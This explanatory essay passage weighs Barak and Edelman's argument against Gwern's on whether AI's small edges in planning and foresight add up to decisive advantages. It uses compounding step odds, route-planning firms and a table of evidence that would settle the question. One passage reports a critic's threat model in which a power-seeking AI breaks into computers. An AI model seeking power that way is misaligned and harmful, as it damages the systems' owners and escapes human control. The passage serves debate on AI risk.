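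Long plans can magnify an advantage in the same way. Suppose any mistake ruins the plan, and one planner gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. Over ten steps, their chances of success are about 35 and 60 per cent. Over 50 steps, they are about 0.5 and 7.7 per cent, which makes the better planner about 15 times as likely to succeed. Skill matters more as the plan gets longer, which seems to contradict Barak and Edelman.

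Gwern's argument applies to failures caused by blunders, which a better planner can avoid, while Barak and Edelman's applies to failures caused by events that nobody can foresee. If bad luck also ruins one step in ten for both planners, the better one is still 15 times as likely to complete all 50 steps, but it fails more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Small advantages also accumulate only if the planner makes many attempts or can reinvest its gains. UPS plans tens of thousands of routes a day, so a saving of 1 per cent is almost certain to increase its profits. The delivery firm enters only one city, so a slightly better chance of choosing well may make no difference.

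A planner can improve its odds by changing the contest. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that finds its way poorly until somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Similarly, the delivery firm could worry less about its rival's psychology and compete on the cost of its routes, which it can model well. Another critic of Barak and Edelman argued that an AI seeking power would likewise avoid complicated long-term plans and rely on skills such as breaking into computers, where it can test its work quickly.

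Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at hacking and technology, but again answer that the defenders will have similar tools. The opponent may also refuse to compete on those terms. For example, if the firm found cheaper routes, its rival could persuade the council to ban vans, and the two would again be competing in a field that nobody can model well.

### What evidence would decide it?

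Both sides accept that AI can far outperform people when the task is short and the result is easy to check, and that nobody can predict the distant future in detail. The table lists their disagreements and some observations that would support each side.

| Point of disagreement | Evidence for a large AI advantage | Evidence for a small one |
|---|---|---|
| Does better foresight stop paying off? | AI's lead over people is as large on five-year questions as on one-month questions | The lead disappears within a year or two |
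| Do people with AI keep up with AI alone? | Firms run by AI beat firms where people use the same AI | Mixed teams do as well or better |
| Does strategic skill need real practice? | AI succeeds in an unfamiliar industry at the first attempt | It succeeds only where it has already worked for years |
| Do small advantages accumulate? | AI-run firms pull further ahead each year | Rivals copy them or react, and the lead stays small |
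| Can AI do work that nobody can easily check? | Expert reviewers begin to accept AI agents' research | They keep rejecting it while scores on checkable tasks rise |

Researchers could test the second of these now by adding firms run by people with AI advisers to a simulation such as *CoffeeBench*. The result would apply only to the simulated market, but it would be a measurement rather than an analogy with chess. The question about foresight will take years to settle, because researchers have to wait to see whether the forecasts were right.
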